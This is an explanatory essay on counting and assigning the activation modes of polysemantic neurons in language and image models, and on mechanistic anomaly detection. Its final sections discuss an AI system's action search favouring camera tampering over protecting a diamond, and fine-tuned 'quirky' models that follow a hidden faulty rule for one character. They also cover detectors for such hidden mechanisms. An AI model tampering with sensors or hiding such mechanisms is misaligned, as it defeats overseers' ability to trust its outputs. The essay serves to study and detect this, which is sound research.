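Neuron 12085 in layer 5 of Llama illustrates the difficulty. NeuronScope gives it three descriptions: the token "Rolla" (a city in Missouri), the names of towns linked to notable institutions or events, and the names of any populated places. Every text that fits the first presumably also fits the third, and so do most towns that fit the second. An earlier method gave it one description, the names of certain US cities, often near a mention of a university. Most people would probably count one mode, or perhaps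 two if "Rolla" has an unusually strong effect.

Llama's neurons averaged about twice as many modes as those of the other two models and also had the lowest prediction scores. In PRISM's results too, the model with the most varied descriptions was the one whose neurons the descriptions predicted worst. Some of Llama's extra modes may just be inaccurate descriptions. The averages also don't represent a typical neuron, because Liu and colleagues studied the 200 neurons in each layer that activated most often, and we might expect such neurons to have more modes than average.

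### Choosing the number of groups

A fixed number of groups, k, can be too high or too low for a given neuron. One neuron in the PRISM study responds to units of time, but k-means still divided its excerpts into five groups. This mistake was noticeable because Gemini mentioned units of time in almost every description, which gave the descriptions a high similarity score. Errors from a low k are harder to notice. If a rare mode accounts for 1% of the 1,000 excerpts, k-means will probably put those ten excerpts into a larger group. Gemini sees only 20 excerpts from that group, and they may include none from the rare mode. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) always uses two groups, which is enough to test whether a neuron is polysemantic but not to count its modes.

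Researchers can set a minimum distance between groups instead of fixing k. Four inputs on a line at 0, 1, 10 and 11 form two groups if the minimum is 5, four if it is 0.5, and one if it is 20. *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors* (2023) uses such a threshold and finds two clusters for one neuron in an image classifier, general underwater scenes such as coral and scuba divers. This neuron is much like the turtle-and-diver unit that Nguyen and colleagues could not classify. A larger minimum distance would presumably have given one cluster, and we cannot determine the right threshold from the neuron itself. Density-based algorithms like HDBSCAN, which Bağcı and colleagues also use in DUNE, replace the threshold with a minimum group size.

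Another option is to try several values of k and keep the one with the best silhouette score. For each input, let a be its average distance to the rest of its own group and b its average distance to the nearest other group. The silhouette is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

and the score for a grouping is the average over all inputs. It is close to 1 when the groups are compact and far apart. For the four inputs above, the grouping {0, 1} and {10, 11} scores 0.90, and splitting off 0 and 1 as separate groups lowers the score to 0.45.

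The silhouette can only be computed for two or more groups, since b is otherwise undefined. Four inputs at 0, 1, 2 and 3 are evenly spaced, yet splitting them in the middle scores 0.47, the highest of any grouping, so a researcher who picked the highest score would report two modes.

Comparing the score with what unstructured data would give could fix this. *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* tries this by randomly rotating the inputs' representations and recalculating the silhouette. But rotation leaves all distances unchanged, so the rotated data should have the same silhouette as the original, apart from randomness in the clustering. Generating a single cloud of points with the same overall spread as the real inputs, and checking whether the real inputs split more cleanly than the cloud, would be more informative.

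### Strong activations and borrowed similarities

PRISM and NeuronScope both use mainly strong activations. If one mode of a feature produces high values and another produces moderate ones, as in some of the neurons that Haider and colleagues studied, examples of the first can fill the whole sample. PRISM also averages activations over each excerpt, which favours modes that recur throughout a text over modes that respond strongly to a single word. For example, one activation of 10 in a 512-token excerpt gives an average of 0.02, whereas a hundred activations of 1 give 0.2.

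Kopf and colleagues sampled from each quarter of the activation range in GPT-2 XL. The best descriptions from the top quarter scored 0.85, the same as those from the top 1%. Those from the bottom quarter scored 0.69, about the same as descriptions of randomly grouped sentences. The lower ranges may still contain modes. A description scores well only if matching texts activate the feature more than unrelated texts do, so an accurate description of a moderate mode could score poorly.

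The results also depend on the representation used for clustering. PRISM's embedding model represents a whole excerpt, but the feature may have responded to only a few words of it. A feature that fires on the word "Tuesday" could produce separate groups for sport, politics and cooking. Gemini might describe these groups by the marked token they share or by their topics. Embeddings can also split a single mode by word sense. A good embedding model would distinguish the two senses of "bank", but many of the neurons that Ait Hou and Hwa studied respond mainly to spelling.

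### The BERT interpretability illusion

The choice of dataset can change both the descriptions and the count, as with the BERT neuron whose top sentences looked different on Quora and Wikipedia. Bolukbasi and colleagues checked whether annotators would find patterns in any set of sentences. Two annotators looked at each set of ten without knowing whether it contained top-activating sentences or a random sample. Both found a pattern in 80% of the top-activating sets for neurons and 82% of those for random directions, but in only 14% of the random samples. The patterns in the top sentences were therefore mostly real, but their number depended on the annotator. One recorded an average of 0.56 patterns per set and another 1.6.

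The illusion wasn't due to a few unusual sentences either. In the Quora dataset, the 1% of sentences farthest from the others accounted for 48% of top activations, but the illusion persisted after Bolukbasi and colleagues removed those sentences.

Pooling several datasets can still miss modes. When Bolukbasi and colleagues compared the ten highest activations of a neuron in two datasets, the ranges overlapped in only 38% of cases. In the other 62%, all ten values from one dataset were higher than all ten from the other, so a pooled top ten would contain sentences from one dataset only and the other dataset's patterns would disappear. NeuronScope draws its texts from both chatbot conversations and web pages, which gives it more variety than a single source, but it could have the same problem.

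Later work suggests that some descriptions do carry over between datasets. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) examines neurons that promote a specific next token. The prompts that activated them most came from at least two parts of The Pile, a collection of varied text datasets. The paper argues that such neurons should be less prone to the illusion because they have a consistent effect on the output. It acknowledges that the illusion could still occur if a neuron responds strongly only in one kind of text.

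In *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026), a classifier was given only published descriptions of SAE features, and these descriptions came from other datasets. It predicted better than chance whether the features responded to agency, events or setting in the new stories. But a description can hold in new data and still leave out several of a feature's modes. Kopf and colleagues, who used a single web corpus for PRISM, list dependence on the corpus as a limitation.

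### What would make a count trustworthy?

A mode is more credible if it appears in several datasets. Bolukbasi and colleagues tested this without annotators by dividing each dataset's sentences into five bands by a neuron's activation and checking whether the frequency of a given word rose or fell steadily from band to band. Within single datasets, 23% to 30% of the pairs of neurons and words showed a steady trend, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. Only about 1.6% of pairs showed a trend in the same direction in all four datasets, but chance would produce this in about one pair in 100 million if the datasets were independent. Most of the word patterns were therefore specific to some datasets, while a minority reflected something more general about the neuron.

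Failing to find a mode in one dataset is weaker evidence than finding it, because the dataset may lack the right inputs. For each mode found in one dataset, researchers should therefore look for matching inputs in the others, or write some, and check whether the feature responds.

Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, do something similar for image classifiers. They cluster the 20 images that activate a neuron most, propose concepts for each cluster, and generate new pictures of each concept. One neuron in the classifier ResNet-18 had two proposed concepts, "curly dense coat" and "small round beards". The pictures of curly coats activated it 98% of the time and the pictures of beards 26%, so they kept only the first concept. On a larger classifier, concepts from their full method activated the neurons 86% of the time on average, versus 58% for the best earlier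 method.

A description that is too broad can still pass a test like this. A generated picture of a curly coat probably shows a whole dog, so it doesn't reveal whether the coat matters. *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* (Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi, 2025) addresses the same problem in text by testing descriptions on sentences that closely resemble the activating ones but don't activate the feature. The equivalent for the curly coat would be pictures of smooth-haired dogs.

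Predicting activations on held-out inputs is a more general check, but the result depends on how researchers choose the inputs. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, imagine a feature that responds to mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, which together make up 0.01% of tokens. A random sample of 1,000 tokens has about a 90% chance of containing neither. If the sample contains neither, a description that omits both triggers could get a perfect score by predicting that the feature never fires.

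Testing only on activating inputs creates another problem if one mode is much more common than the others. If 95% of the activations came from Socrates, a description that left out Los Angeles would still account for 95% of them. A description can therefore score well overall even if it has the wrong number of modes. To support a particular number, researchers would need to test each mode separately and show that removing any mode from the list makes the predictions worse, and that splitting one further doesn't make them much better. NeuronScope already has most of what these tests require, since it scores every description on held-out texts, but it doesn't use the scores to add, merge or remove modes.

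The language model that evaluates the descriptions can also make mistakes. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) compares several measures of interpretability and finds that expensive scores based on language models perform worse than much simpler baselines.

Good predictions don't show that two modes are separate inside the network. "Rolla" and "names of towns" might each predict the neuron's activations well, and so might "towns in Missouri" and "towns elsewhere". If different upstream units drive the neuron in the two cases, that is a reason to count two modes, however they are described. If the same units drive it in the same proportions, the distinction exists only in the descriptions. Neither PRISM nor NeuronScope checks this, but researchers can cluster the upstream contributions and see whether the groups match the described modes.

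Downstream effects may also matter. *Understanding AI from the Inside* counts a neuron as polysemantic only if changing its activation affects the model's behaviour for both concepts. By that standard, a neuron that fires for cats and cars would not be polysemantic if later layers did not use its activation when a car was present, even if its inputs separated cleanly into two groups.

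## Which mode is active on a given input?

The most direct way to find out why a unit fired on a particular input is to list how much each upstream unit added to its weighted sum. This list is the contribution vector. The entry for upstream unit i is its weight times its activation:

cᵢ = wᵢxᵢ

The cat-and-car unit has a value of 2.2 for both inputs, but the contribution vectors are very different. In the order eyes, whiskers, headlights, grille and edge, the cat gives (2, 1, 0, 0, 0.2) and the car gives (0, 0, 1, 2, 0.2). Cosine similarity, a common way to compare such vectors, is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. These two overlap only in the edge unit, so their similarity is 0.04/5.04, or about 0.01.

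We can assign a new input to a mode by comparing its vector with the known ones. Suppose an image of a poorly lit cat gives (1.5, 0.5, 0, 0, 0.2). The unit's value drops to 1.2, but the new vector's similarity is 0.99 to the cat vector and 0.01 to the car vector.

For some inputs, no single mode is clearly active. If only the eye and grille units are on, each at 1, the unit still fires, with a value of 1. Its contribution vector, (1, 0, 0, 1, 0), is equally similar to both known vectors (0.63). A program that picks the nearest mode will return one of them anyway, but the choice is arbitrary.

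Further back in the network, no single weight connects an upstream unit to the unit of interest. The usual substitute is the gradient, which is the rate at which the unit's value a changes as the upstream activation changes:

cᵢ = xᵢ · ∂a/∂xᵢ

One layer back, the gradient of an active ReLU unit is wᵢ, so this formula gives the same vector as before. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides the unit's value among the units one layer back in proportion to their contributions, then divides each share among the units in the layer before that, and so on. If the eye unit's share is 2, and three quarters of its own input came from a pupil detector, the pupil detector gets 1.5.

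### PURE

Dreyer and colleagues turned this idea into a procedure for image classifiers, PURE. It has four steps for each unit:

1. Find the 100 test images that activate the unit most.
2. For each image, compute gradient times activation for every unit in the layer below.
3. Group the resulting vectors with k-means, usually into two groups, and average each group to get its centroid.
4. For a new image, compute the same kind of vector and assign the image to the nearest centroid.

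The method was applied to the second-to-last layer of three classifiers, ResNet-34, ResNet-50 and ResNet-101. The images that activated one unit separated into hairy dogs and mazes, and those that activated another separated into printed letters and orcas.

To score the groups, Dreyer and colleagues cropped each image to the part that mattered to the unit and measured the crops' similarity with CLIP, a separate network that places images with similar content close together. Good groups should be compact and far apart by this measure. PURE's groups scored better than groups formed from the activations of the unit's whole layer, on all three classifiers and for every number of groups from two to five. On ResNet-101, they scored close to the near-ideal baseline, which used the vision network DINOv2 to group the crops by appearance.

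The scores come from the same 100 images that formed the groups, so they don't measure how often PURE assigns a new image correctly. CLIP is also an imperfect measure. For example, unit 271 seems to respond to triangular shapes, which occur in both toy windmills and dogs' ears. CLIP separates the dogs from the windmills, although the unit may be detecting the same thing in both.

PURE can also form groups for the wrong reason. When many of a unit's top images come from one class, such as lacewings, their contribution vectors are so alike that the class forms one group and all the other images form the second. With k fixed at two, every unit gets two groups. When Dreyer and colleagues instead grouped each unit's images by their CLIP embeddings, the images within a group became more alike for most of ResNet-50's 2,048 units. The improvement was larger for a few hundred units, which suggests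 these are more polysemantic. For the others, assigning inputs to one of two "modes" may mean very little.

The distance measure also affects which mode an input is assigned to. Suppose one mode's centroid is (10, 0), another's is (0, 1), and a weak example of the first mode has the contribution vector (3, 0). Its Euclidean distance is 7 from its own centroid and about 3.2 from the other, so it is assigned to the wrong mode. Bağcı and colleagues avoid this by scaling every contribution vector to length 1, so that only the relative contributions of the upstream units matter.

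The same approach works in language models. *Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings* (2024) multiplies a neuron's input weights, entry by entry, by the vector that enters its layer. It then merges similar examples until the remaining groups are more than a set distance apart. This produces a hierarchy, which is useful when only some of a neuron's modes are related.

### Why whole-layer activations can mislead

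*Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors*, by Laura O'Mahony and co-authors, describes the activation-based method that Dreyer and colleagues compared with PURE. The method takes the images that activate a neuron most, clusters them by the activations of the whole layer, and turns each cluster into a concept vector, a direction in the layer's activation space. In the classifier O'Mahony's team used, neuron 35 responds to apples and to sports fields. One of its concept vectors responds most to round shapes with a stem cavity, and the other to large green areas such as football pitches.

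A concept vector can show that an image contains apple-like content, but not that this content made neuron 35 fire. This matters when images vary in ways that are irrelevant to the neuron. For example, the top images for the horizon-vegetation neuron sometimes include aeroplanes or boats. Suppose the layer has one unit each for vegetation, aeroplanes and boats, and its activations are (5, 8, 0) for an image with an aeroplane and (5, 0, 8) for one with a boat. The cosine similarity of these vectors is only 0.28, so clustering would tend to separate the two images. But if the upstream aeroplane and boat detectors have zero weight into the vegetation unit, that unit's contribution vectors are identical for both images.

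Consistent with this, Dreyer and colleagues found that distances between contribution vectors tracked CLIP's distances between the crops more closely than distances between activations did. Whole-layer activations take somewhat less compute because they don't require a backward pass.

### Can the unit's own value identify the mode?

NeuronLens, the value-band method of Haider and colleagues, takes even less computation because it uses only the neuron's value. It attributes a value to a label if the value lies within 2.5 standard deviations of that label's mean. If the label's values follow a bell curve, this range covers nearly 99% of them.

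Such wide ranges overlap unless the means are far apart. Suppose two labels have the same σ and their means differ by 2σ. About 69% of the second label's values then fall inside the first label's range. Even the best single threshold, halfway between the means, would misassign 16% of each label's values.

Haider and colleagues also measured how much the values for each pair of labels overlapped. The table gives the share of comparisons with less than 25% overlap.

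| Model | Encyclopedia topics | News categories | Emotions |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 86% | 52% | 56% |
| GPT-2 | 67% | 23% | 22% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 27% | 18% | 4% |

BERT and GPT-2 had been fine-tuned for these tasks, but Llama had not. Training a model to predict labels tends to separate its activations by label, especially in late layers, so fine-tuning may be a large part of why the ranges in BERT are clean.

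The intervention results are consistent with partial separation. When Haider and colleagues silenced the neurons most relevant to one news category in Llama, accuracy fell by 93 percentage points on that category and by 66 on the others. Silencing them only within the target category's activation range reduced accuracy on the target just as much, but the drop on the others shrank to 48 points. If the ranges had separated the categories cleanly, accuracy on the others would have barely fallen. GPT-2 came much closer to this on encyclopedia topics, where the drop on other categories shrank from 15 points to 1.5.

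The cat and the car in the worked example both give 2.2, so a rule based on the value alone will be right only half the time if the two are equally common. The weakened car, which gives 1.0, is no easier to identify, because a faint cat with contributions (1, 0.8, 0, 0, 0.2) also gives 1.0. The value can still give a useful first guess when the values of two modes rarely overlap in labelled data.

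### Checking an assignment by ablation

If an input activates a unit through its cat mode, silencing the upstream units that carry that mode should reduce the unit's activation. Silencing them on an input assigned to the car mode should have little effect. The table shows this test for the unit in the worked example, along with two inputs that a nearest-centroid rule can't assign to a mode.

| Input | Intact | Eyes and whiskers silenced | Headlights and grille silenced |
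|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 2.2 | 0 | 2.2 |
| Car | 2.2 | 2.2 | 0 |
| Cat sitting on a car | 5.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Eyes and grille only | 1 | 0 | 0 |

An image of a cat sitting on a car is equally similar to both modes, and so is an image that combines eyes with a grille. Ablation distinguishes the two cases. The cat or the car alone is enough to activate the unit, but the eyes and grille activate it only together, so that image belongs to neither mode.

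One layer back, the result of the ablation follows from arithmetic, because silencing a set of units lowers the weighted sum by exactly their total contribution. The test is still useful for checking whether the two modes depend on separate units. Further back, it also checks the attributions themselves, which can be wrong. For example, suppose a network computes

v = 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂)

and both inputs are 1. Then v is 1, and small changes to either input have no effect, so gradient times activation gives both a contribution of zero. Setting both to zero nevertheless lowers v from 1 to 0.

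Setting an upstream unit to zero affects every unit it feeds, so a test of one downstream unit should cut only the paths that lead to that unit. Zero can also be an unusual value for an upstream unit, in which case the unit's average value may be a better replacement. Silencing a random set of upstream units, of the same size as the set being tested, shows how much damage to expect from removing any set of that size.

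*ADAG* (2026) includes a small example on a language model. It starts from an attribution graph, a map of how features at different layers contributed to one output, and clusters the graph's neurons by role. On a prompt where the model answered "Austin" with 96.5% probability, silencing a cluster labelled as promoting capital cities changed the top answer to "Texas". Silencing a cluster for Dallas and Texas lowered "Austin" to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. Most clusters had little effect on the top answers when silenced alone. This is good evidence that the influential clusters did what their labels suggest on that prompt, but the example omits the other half of the test, which is to silence them on inputs where they shouldn't matter.

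*DifFRACT* (2026) describes a more systematic check for diffusion models, the type of network behind many image generators. The check silences each of the 30 most influential features in an attribution graph in turn and compares the change in each of the other 29 with the graph's prediction, for a total of 870 comparisons per graph. This is necessary because an attribution graph can be internally consistent and still make wrong predictions about the original network.

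### When the upstream units have several modes

Contribution vectors separate modes less well when the upstream units are themselves multifaceted. Suppose a single "round and shiny" unit replaces the eye and headlight units. The contribution vectors, in the order round and shiny, whiskers, grille, edge, are now (2, 1, 0, 0.2) for the cat and (1, 0, 2, 0.2) for the car. Their similarity rises from 0.01 to 0.40. If the cat and the car used all the upstream units in the same proportions, the two vectors would point in the same direction and the modes would be impossible to distinguish at that layer.

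One option is to trace the contributions back another layer, where separate units may detect parts of eyes and parts of headlights. This also helps when a unit takes all its input from the cat-and-car unit, because one layer of contributions can't separate its modes. Dreyer and colleagues suggest clustering on full circuits as future work. Another option is to keep the layer and replace its units with features that have fewer modes, such as the entries of a learned dictionary.

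Both options involve larger circuits, and recent studies have reached different conclusions about how reliably researchers can recover these. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, extracted a circuit for each of 1,000 examples of six tasks, including addition and multiple-choice science questions, in five language models. Each circuit contained the 10% of nodes with the highest attribution scores. They did this once with individual neurons as nodes and once with attention heads and whole layers of neurons as nodes.

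They measured consistency by taking the nodes that appeared in at least half of a task's circuits and calculating how much of a typical circuit this shared set covered. To measure specificity, they silenced a task's shared set and compared the loss of accuracy on that task with the loss from silencing other tasks' sets. They used two attribution methods, EAP-IG, which averages gradients along a path from a corrupted input to the real one, and RelP, which uses a form of LRP.

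| Nodes | Method | Share of a circuit covered | Extra loss from silencing own set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Components | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Components | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

Large components are too coarse to show which mode is active, because almost every task uses them. Neurons are much more specific, but few recur across examples of the same task. Sparse autoencoder features behaved much like neurons in the one model where Li and Subramani tested them.

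The low figure for neurons could partly reflect multiple modes. Suppose a model solves a task in three equally common ways that use entirely different neurons. Each neuron would appear in a third of the circuits, so none would reach the 50% threshold and the shared set would be empty, even if each way always used the same neurons. Clustering the per-example circuits before combining them would show whether this is happening.

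The two attribution methods often disagree, which is a more serious problem for mode assignment. Their component circuits for the same task had an overlap of 0.23, measured as the number of nodes in both circuits divided by the number in either. Under EAP-IG, the circuits of two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56, so changing the method altered the circuit more than changing the task did.

Repeating the same method can also produce a different circuit. *CircuitSteer* (2026) resampled the examples used to find two circuits in Gemma-2-2B, and the connections overlapped by 0.58 for one and 0.77 for the other. The directions computed from the circuits to change the model's behaviour were much more stable, with cosine similarities of 0.90 to 0.97. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) finds that circuits for image classes become more consistent when more images are used to find them. *Certified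 Circuits* (2026) repeatedly deletes random parts of the data, and circuits from independent runs on 100 image classes overlapped by 0.973 on average. But these are circuits for whole classes, and averaging over many images can hide differences between modes.

*CIRCUS* (2026) varies the thresholds that decide which connections to keep in one prompt's attribution graph, and scores each connection by how often it is kept. This helps when there is only one input, because there are no other examples to average over. A connection kept at every setting is a safer basis for assigning the input to a mode than one kept at a single setting.

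Features also have thresholds. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, studied autoencoders that score every feature and keep only the k highest. A feature just below the cutoff is set to zero, but a slight change can make it active at nearly full strength. Silencing one feature changed which features were kept at the next layer in 74% to 89% of cases, whereas standard attribution graphs treat the selection as fixed. In one pair of autoencoders, the graph's median error was 74% of the size of the true change. Reapplying the cutoff after the predicted change reduced this to 12%.

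However, the corrected predictions forecast the model's output on a grammar task less accurately, with an average error of 0.285 compared with 0.146 for the standard graph. The features that crossed the cutoff greatly changed the list of active features but accounted for little of the change in behaviour. Two inputs can therefore have noticeably different lists of active upstream features and still activate a unit through the same mode. Comparing the sizes of contributions, including those from features just below the cutoff, should be more reliable than comparing lists.

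### Which weights does an input need?

Parameter decomposition divides a network's weights into components and estimates which ones the network needs for a given input. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) proposed that the components should add up to the original weights, that the network should need as few of them as possible for any one input, and that each should be as simple as possible. Their method worked on toy networks but used a lot of memory, because each component took as much as the whole network.

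Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, reduced the cost by dividing each weight matrix W into simpler pieces:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each piece measures how strongly the layer's input x points in the direction v and adds that amount of u to the layer's output. A small auxiliary network predicts each piece's causal importance g, between 0 and 1. If g is 0, scaling the piece down by any amount should leave the network's output unchanged. If g is 1, the piece has to stay intact. During training, the method scales every piece by a random factor between g and 1 and penalises high values of g and changes in the output.

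*Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) defines the contribution of a piece of the weight matrix as g(vᵀx), where g is the piece's importance and vᵀx is the strength of its input. A list of these contributions is a contribution vector whose entries correspond to pieces of the matrix instead of upstream units.

Leaving out the edge, we could split the worked unit's weights (1, 1, 1, 1) into a cat piece (1, 1, 0, 0) and a car piece (0, 0, 1, 1). On a cat, the car piece contributes nothing, so the method can remove it, and the remaining piece identifies the mode. But both pieces write to the same unit, so their sum is also a valid single piece. Each input requires one piece whether or not the two are merged, so minimising the number of pieces per input gives no reason to separate the modes.

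Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, saw signs of this problem. Some of their pieces took part in two unrelated computations, depending on whether the input pointed along v or in the opposite direction. To discourage merging, they penalize pieces more heavily for being active often. If g is either 0 or 1, each use of a piece adds log₂(1 + n) to the penalty, where n is the number of times the piece is active in the batch. For a batch of 50 cats and 50 cars, a merged piece adds log₂(101) ≈ 6.66 per input and separate pieces add log₂(51) ≈ 5.67, so separating the modes gives a lower penalty.

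They also replaced some of the random scaling with an adversary that searches for the most damaging combination. With these changes, they decomposed a 67-million-parameter language model. It needed about 205 of some 10,000 active pieces for each token. Using only the pieces with g above zero raised the model's prediction loss from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12% of its training. The decomposition withstood 20 steps of adversarial search fairly well but failed badly at 160. The pieces it selects therefore approximate what the model uses.

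Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, decomposed only the weights that matter for chosen inputs. In one experiment, a small language model completed the Python lines "import numpy as" and "import pandas as" with "np" and "pd". Some of the resulting pieces mattered for only one line and others for both. Turning off the numpy pieces removed the "np" completion but barely affected "pd" or ordinary text, and turning off the pandas pieces did the reverse. Swapping the outputs of two matching pieces made the model complete numpy with "pd" and pandas with "np".

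The ablation test for modes detects the same pattern, but in the value of one unit rather than in the model's output. If the cat-and-car unit fires for a car but later layers rely on other car detectors, removing the unit's car piece won't change the output. The piece then has low causal importance even though it made the unit fire. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore also record how strongly each piece responds to its input, whether or not the response affects the output. This local measure is more relevant to mode assignment.

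## Can a mode that nobody has catalogued be recognised?

Matching an input to the closest mode on a list always returns one of the listed modes, even when the right one is missing. Suppose the trusted data for the cat-and-car unit contain only cats and cars. A photograph of a wire fence drives the generic edge unit to 16 while the other four upstream units stay at 0. The unit's value is 0.2 × 16 − 1 = 2.2, the same as for the cat and the car. The fence's contribution vector, (0, 0, 0, 0, 3.2), has a similarity of only 0.09 to each known vector. Requiring a minimum similarity would flag the fence as something new.

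This works because the fence reaches the unit through an unusual mix of upstream units. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022), a proposal from the Alignment Research Center, an AI alignment theory group, includes a case where this method could fail. A program draws an image from a string of 10,000 bits, which specify lines, circles, squares and single pixels. A detector fires if there is a square near the centre. It usually fires because the bits specified a square, but occasionally four separate lines happen to form one. If the detector adds up four edge units, its contribution vector is the same in both cases. The cases differ only further back, in whether the program drew the edges as a square or as separate lines.

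### Mechanistic anomaly detection

ARC calls the general task mechanistic anomaly detection. Researchers start with a trusted set of inputs on which a model produces an output for normal reasons. When a new input leads to the same output, they ask whether the model produced it for the same reasons.

Let f be any number that the model computes, and let E[f] be its average over the trusted set. For a new input x*, we ask how much of the difference f(x*) − E[f] comes from whatever makes f vary on the trusted set. Suppose half of the trusted images for the cat-and-car unit show a cat or a car and give 2.2, and the rest give 0. The average is 1.1, so the fence, which also gives 2.2, is 1.1 above it. Cat parts and car parts explain all of the variation on the trusted set, but none of the 1.1 difference between the fence and the average.

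Ordinary outlier detection flags unusual inputs, so it can miss a mechanistic anomaly on an input that looks normal. It can also flag a strange input that the model processes in the usual way.

ARC's main example is a diamond in a vault. A model predicts what the security cameras will show over the next hour, and the feature of interest is its prediction that they will show the diamond. This feature has at least two modes. The model may predict that the diamond will stay in the vault, or it may predict that someone will tamper with the cameras so that the diamond only appears to stay there. In the trusted data, the diamond appears on camera only because it is there.

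The two cases matter when an AI system uses such a model to choose actions. If tampering with the cameras is easier than protecting the diamond, a search for actions that produce good-looking camera footage will tend to find tampering.

ARC argues that the normal explanation for the footage should fail if a thief swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames. Normally the image is stable because light reflects off an arrangement of atoms that barely changes under small disturbances. After a swap, the image stays the same only because the thief designed the fake to look identical. Even an atom-for-atom replica would break the normal explanation, because the original atoms would not have stayed in place.

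This standard may be too strict. If a guard catches the thief at the door and puts the diamond back, the normal explanation fails because the diamond was moved a long way, but nobody would want to treat the guard's action as tampering. A looser explanation, such as "the diamond is in the vault at the end", would cover this case, but someone would have to choose how loose to make it, just as someone has to choose a level of detail when counting modes.

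Labelled examples would make the task much easier, because researchers could train a probe (a small classifier that reads the model's activations) to separate the two modes. But *MAD Agenda*, a set of research notes, points out that there is no reason to expect a probe to respond correctly to a mechanism absent from its training data. A detector for unknown modes therefore has to learn what is normal from the trusted set alone.

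### Quirky language models

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested how well such detectors work. They fine-tuned the language models Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on questions about topics such as arithmetic, city populations and sentiment. Every prompt named a character, and the models learned to answer correctly when it was Alice and to follow a faulty rule when it was Bob. The faulty rule sometimes gives the right answer, so both ways of answering can produce the same output.

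An earlier version of these datasets used only the names Alice and Bob, so a detector could do well just by checking whether a prompt contained "Alice". Johnston and colleagues therefore used 16 names for each character. The trusted set contained the easiest quarter of the questions, with four of the Alice-like names. The test set contained the hardest quarter, with twelve other names for each character. In a comparison on Mistral, the extra names made detection harder, or at least no easier, on every set of questions except modular addition.

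Many of the detectors used the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input's activations are from the trusted average, relative to how much the trusted activations vary in each direction. A deviation of 3 counts as 3 in a direction where the trusted standard deviation is 1, but as 1 where the standard deviation is 3. Other detectors estimated how the model's yes-or-no answer would change if the output of each attention head were replaced, for example by its average. These estimates form a kind of vector of each head's contribution to the answer. One detector counted how many sparse autoencoder features were active on the test input but had never been active on the trusted set.

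The researchers scored the detectors by AUROC (another name for AUC), which here is the chance that a detector rates a random Bob prompt as more anomalous than a random Alice prompt. The table shows the results for five of the question sets. Both models had learned from each of these five to treat the two characters differently.

| Questions | Mistral, average detector | Mistral, best | Llama, average detector | Llama, best |
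|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squaring | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Multiplication | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Addition | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Sentiment | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.74 |

No detector worked well across all the models and tasks. The "best" columns overstate how well a detector would work in practice, because choosing the best one requires knowing which test prompts are Bob's. The populations result for Llama is hard to interpret because the correct answer for Alice changed from always "true" on the easy questions to always "false" on the hard ones. The sentiment questions had no such extreme shift, so the detectors' failure is clearest there.

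The prompts most relevant to activation modes are those on which Alice and Bob give the same answer. On Mistral, the Mahalanobis detector scored 0.83 on these prompts and 0.79 on prompts where the answers differed, so it was detecting more than wrong answers. It may still have detected the model's recognition of a Bob-like character rather than the faulty rule itself. That signal is useful here because the character determines the rule, but a new mode in another model might not come with a similar signal.

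Detection depended heavily on how far apart the activations for the two characters were. Johnston and colleagues measured this separation by dividing the squared distance between the two average activations by the total variance. No detector did well when this ratio was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. Most detectors that used activations also succeeded and failed on the same cases, with correlations of 0.97 to 0.99 between their scores.

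Detectors that used estimated effects on the answer were more distinctive, with a correlation of 0.60 in one comparison. They were worse overall, but did modestly better than chance in some cases where activations were useless. Simply joining effects and activations didn't help, though these cases suggest that a combination might do better than either alone.

Detectors generally improved when they could also use the unlabelled test prompts. The best average score rose from 0.85 to 0.94 on Mistral and from 0.76 to 0.79 on Llama. EleutherAI's *MAD research update*, from Johnston and Belrose's research group, suggests that the number of modes matters here. Bob has one unusual strategy, which plausibly corresponds to one anomalous mode, so the test set contains many examples of it. If every anomaly were of a different kind, the detectors would have no such group to find.

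### Do two inputs depend on the same weights?

Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, take a different approach that doesn't compare activations. If two inputs rely on the same mechanism, small changes to the weights that implement it should affect both. The method has four steps:

1. Record the model's answer to every trusted and test input, and treat that answer as correct.
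2. Change the weights slightly, using noisy training steps on other trusted data that keep the model close to its original state. Repeat this 1,000 or 2,000 times.
3. After each change, record the loss on every input, which measures how far the model has moved away from its original answer.
4. Correlate the losses for each test input with those for the trusted inputs. A low correlation suggests an anomaly.

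This method estimates influence functions, which researchers normally use to find out how much a training example affects a model's behaviour on another input.

If we changed only the cat-and-car unit's five incoming weights, independently and by similar small amounts, the correlation between the changes in its value on two inputs would be the cosine similarity of their upstream activations. This is 0.98 for the original cat and the poorly lit cat, 0.17 for the cat and the car, and 0.41 for the fence and either the cat or the car.

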